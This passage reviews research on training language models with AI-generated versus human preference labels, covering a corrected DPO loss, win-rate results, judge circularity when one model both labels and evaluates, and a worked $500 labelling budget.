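According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Bai and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback in 2022. They trained a chat assistant on human labels for helpfulness and model labels for harmlessness. The survey also cites the 2023 project AlpacaFarm for the idea that model preferences could replace human ones. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an early comparison with human feedback, from 2023, found that a model could improve on ordinary fine-tuning even when the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained.

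Xia and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. For summaries and dialogue, they started with existing human labels and reversed 40% of them at random to imitate a poor AI labeller. They then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs.

They compared ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, a corrected version on the same labels, and ordinary DPO on all the correct labels. The corrected version minimises

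$$L = L_{\text{model}} - \big(L^{H}_{\text{model}} - L^{H}_{\text{human}}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the average loss on the model labels. The part in brackets compares the losses from model and human labels on the pairs that have both. If a candidate policy has a loss of 0.60 on the model labels, and on the shared pairs a loss of 0.62 with model labels and 0.50 with human ones, the corrected loss is 0.48. When the human-labelled answers come from a different source, the method also reweights them.

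The table shows how often a judge preferred each policy's output to a comparison text. The outputs in the last three rows come from the setting with less randomness.

| Task | Correct labels from | Judge | Mixed labels | Mixed, corrected | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | Sentiment classifier | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | People | GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
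| Dialogue | People | GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI labeller | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the last row, the poor labels came from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, rather than from random flips. It agreed with the larger model 62% of the time. The correction closed 60% of the gap between mixed and correct labels in this test, compared with 77% to 92% in the other three. A real model's errors were apparently harder to correct than random ones, although the tests also differed in other ways.

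The comparison does not include a policy trained only on the 20% of labels known to be correct. By the flip-rate formula, for $N$ pairs, those labels alone are worth $0.20N$ error-free labels. If they replace the noisy model labels on the same pairs, the whole mixture has a 32% error rate and is worth only $0.13N$. Even an ideal weighting of the two kinds of label would raise this to just $0.23N$. Ordinary DPO on the mixture may therefore have done worse than DPO on the correct labels alone.

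The same formula implies that adding model labels without correction always helps when the model mislabels 25% of queries or fewer, provided the human labels are error-free and the model's errors are random. Above 25%, adding them can hurt.

Xia and colleagues prove that a related method, DIPO, produces more accurate preference estimates than human labels alone. But the proof assumes that the labelling model's preference probabilities come ever closer to people's, and a biased model may not meet that condition.

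### When the labelling model is also the judge

In the last row of the table, Qwen3-30B both provided the correct labels and judged the outputs. If it favours long answers, its labels train the policy to write long answers, and it then gives those answers higher scores. The same circularity arises when researchers score a policy with the task reward that generated its labels.

The results are consistent with this effect. With all the correct labels, the dialogue win rate rose by 24 points over the starting model when people labelled and GPT-4o-mini judged, but by 35 points when Qwen3-30B did both. The tests also used different training answers, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

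In the tests of DIPO on summaries and dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B both provided the "human" labels and judged the outputs. The earlier dialogue test had used the same model as the poor labeller. These results show that DIPO can recover Qwen3-1.7B's preferences from noisy labels, but they provide little evidence about people's preferences.

ROVED and SPEAR largely avoid the problem in simulation because the simulator checks whether the robot completed the task. For language models, people would have to compare at least a sample of the outputs without knowing which policy produced them.

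### How to spend $500

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more in 2026, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. Human labels for short clips of behaviour can be much cheaper, at less than $0.01 each by the 2017 estimate.

Suppose a team has $500 to spend on labels, which cost $1 each from people and $0.01 each from a model. Suppose also that people err on 10% of queries, the upper end of the range that Ibarz and colleagues observed, and that the model errs on 38%, as often as Qwen3-1.7B disagreed with the larger model. The team can buy 500 human labels or 50,000 model labels. If all the errors are random, the human labels are equivalent to 320 error-free ones and the model labels to 2,880, nine times as many.

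Now suppose the model is always wrong on one type of query that makes up a fifth of the total, perhaps because the longer answer is worse. On the rest, it errs at random 22.5% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 38%. Of the 50,000 labels, 10,000 now contain the same mistake. Splitting the money equally between people and the model wouldn't fix this, because there would be about 45 correct human labels for that type of query and 5,000 wrong model labels.

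The team could instead first spend $100 on human labels for 100 random queries and compare them with the model's labels. The two sets of labels would agree on about 2 of the 20 difficult queries and 58 of the other 80. If the team recognised the pattern, it could spend $200 on human labels for difficult queries and $200 on 20,000 model labels, keeping only the roughly 16,000 for other queries. The model labels it kept would be worth about 4,800 error-free labels, and the 200 human labels would be worth 128 on the difficult queries, where the model's labels don't help.

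Other methods also direct human effort to particular queries. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels every pair first, and people then correct the labels on pairs that a reward model identifies as hard. For each new pair, *Skywork-Reward-V2* adds similar human-labelled pairs to the language model's prompt as examples. If a reward model has learned a consistent mistake, it may not identify the affected pairs as hard, so finding them would still require human labels on some randomly chosen pairs.
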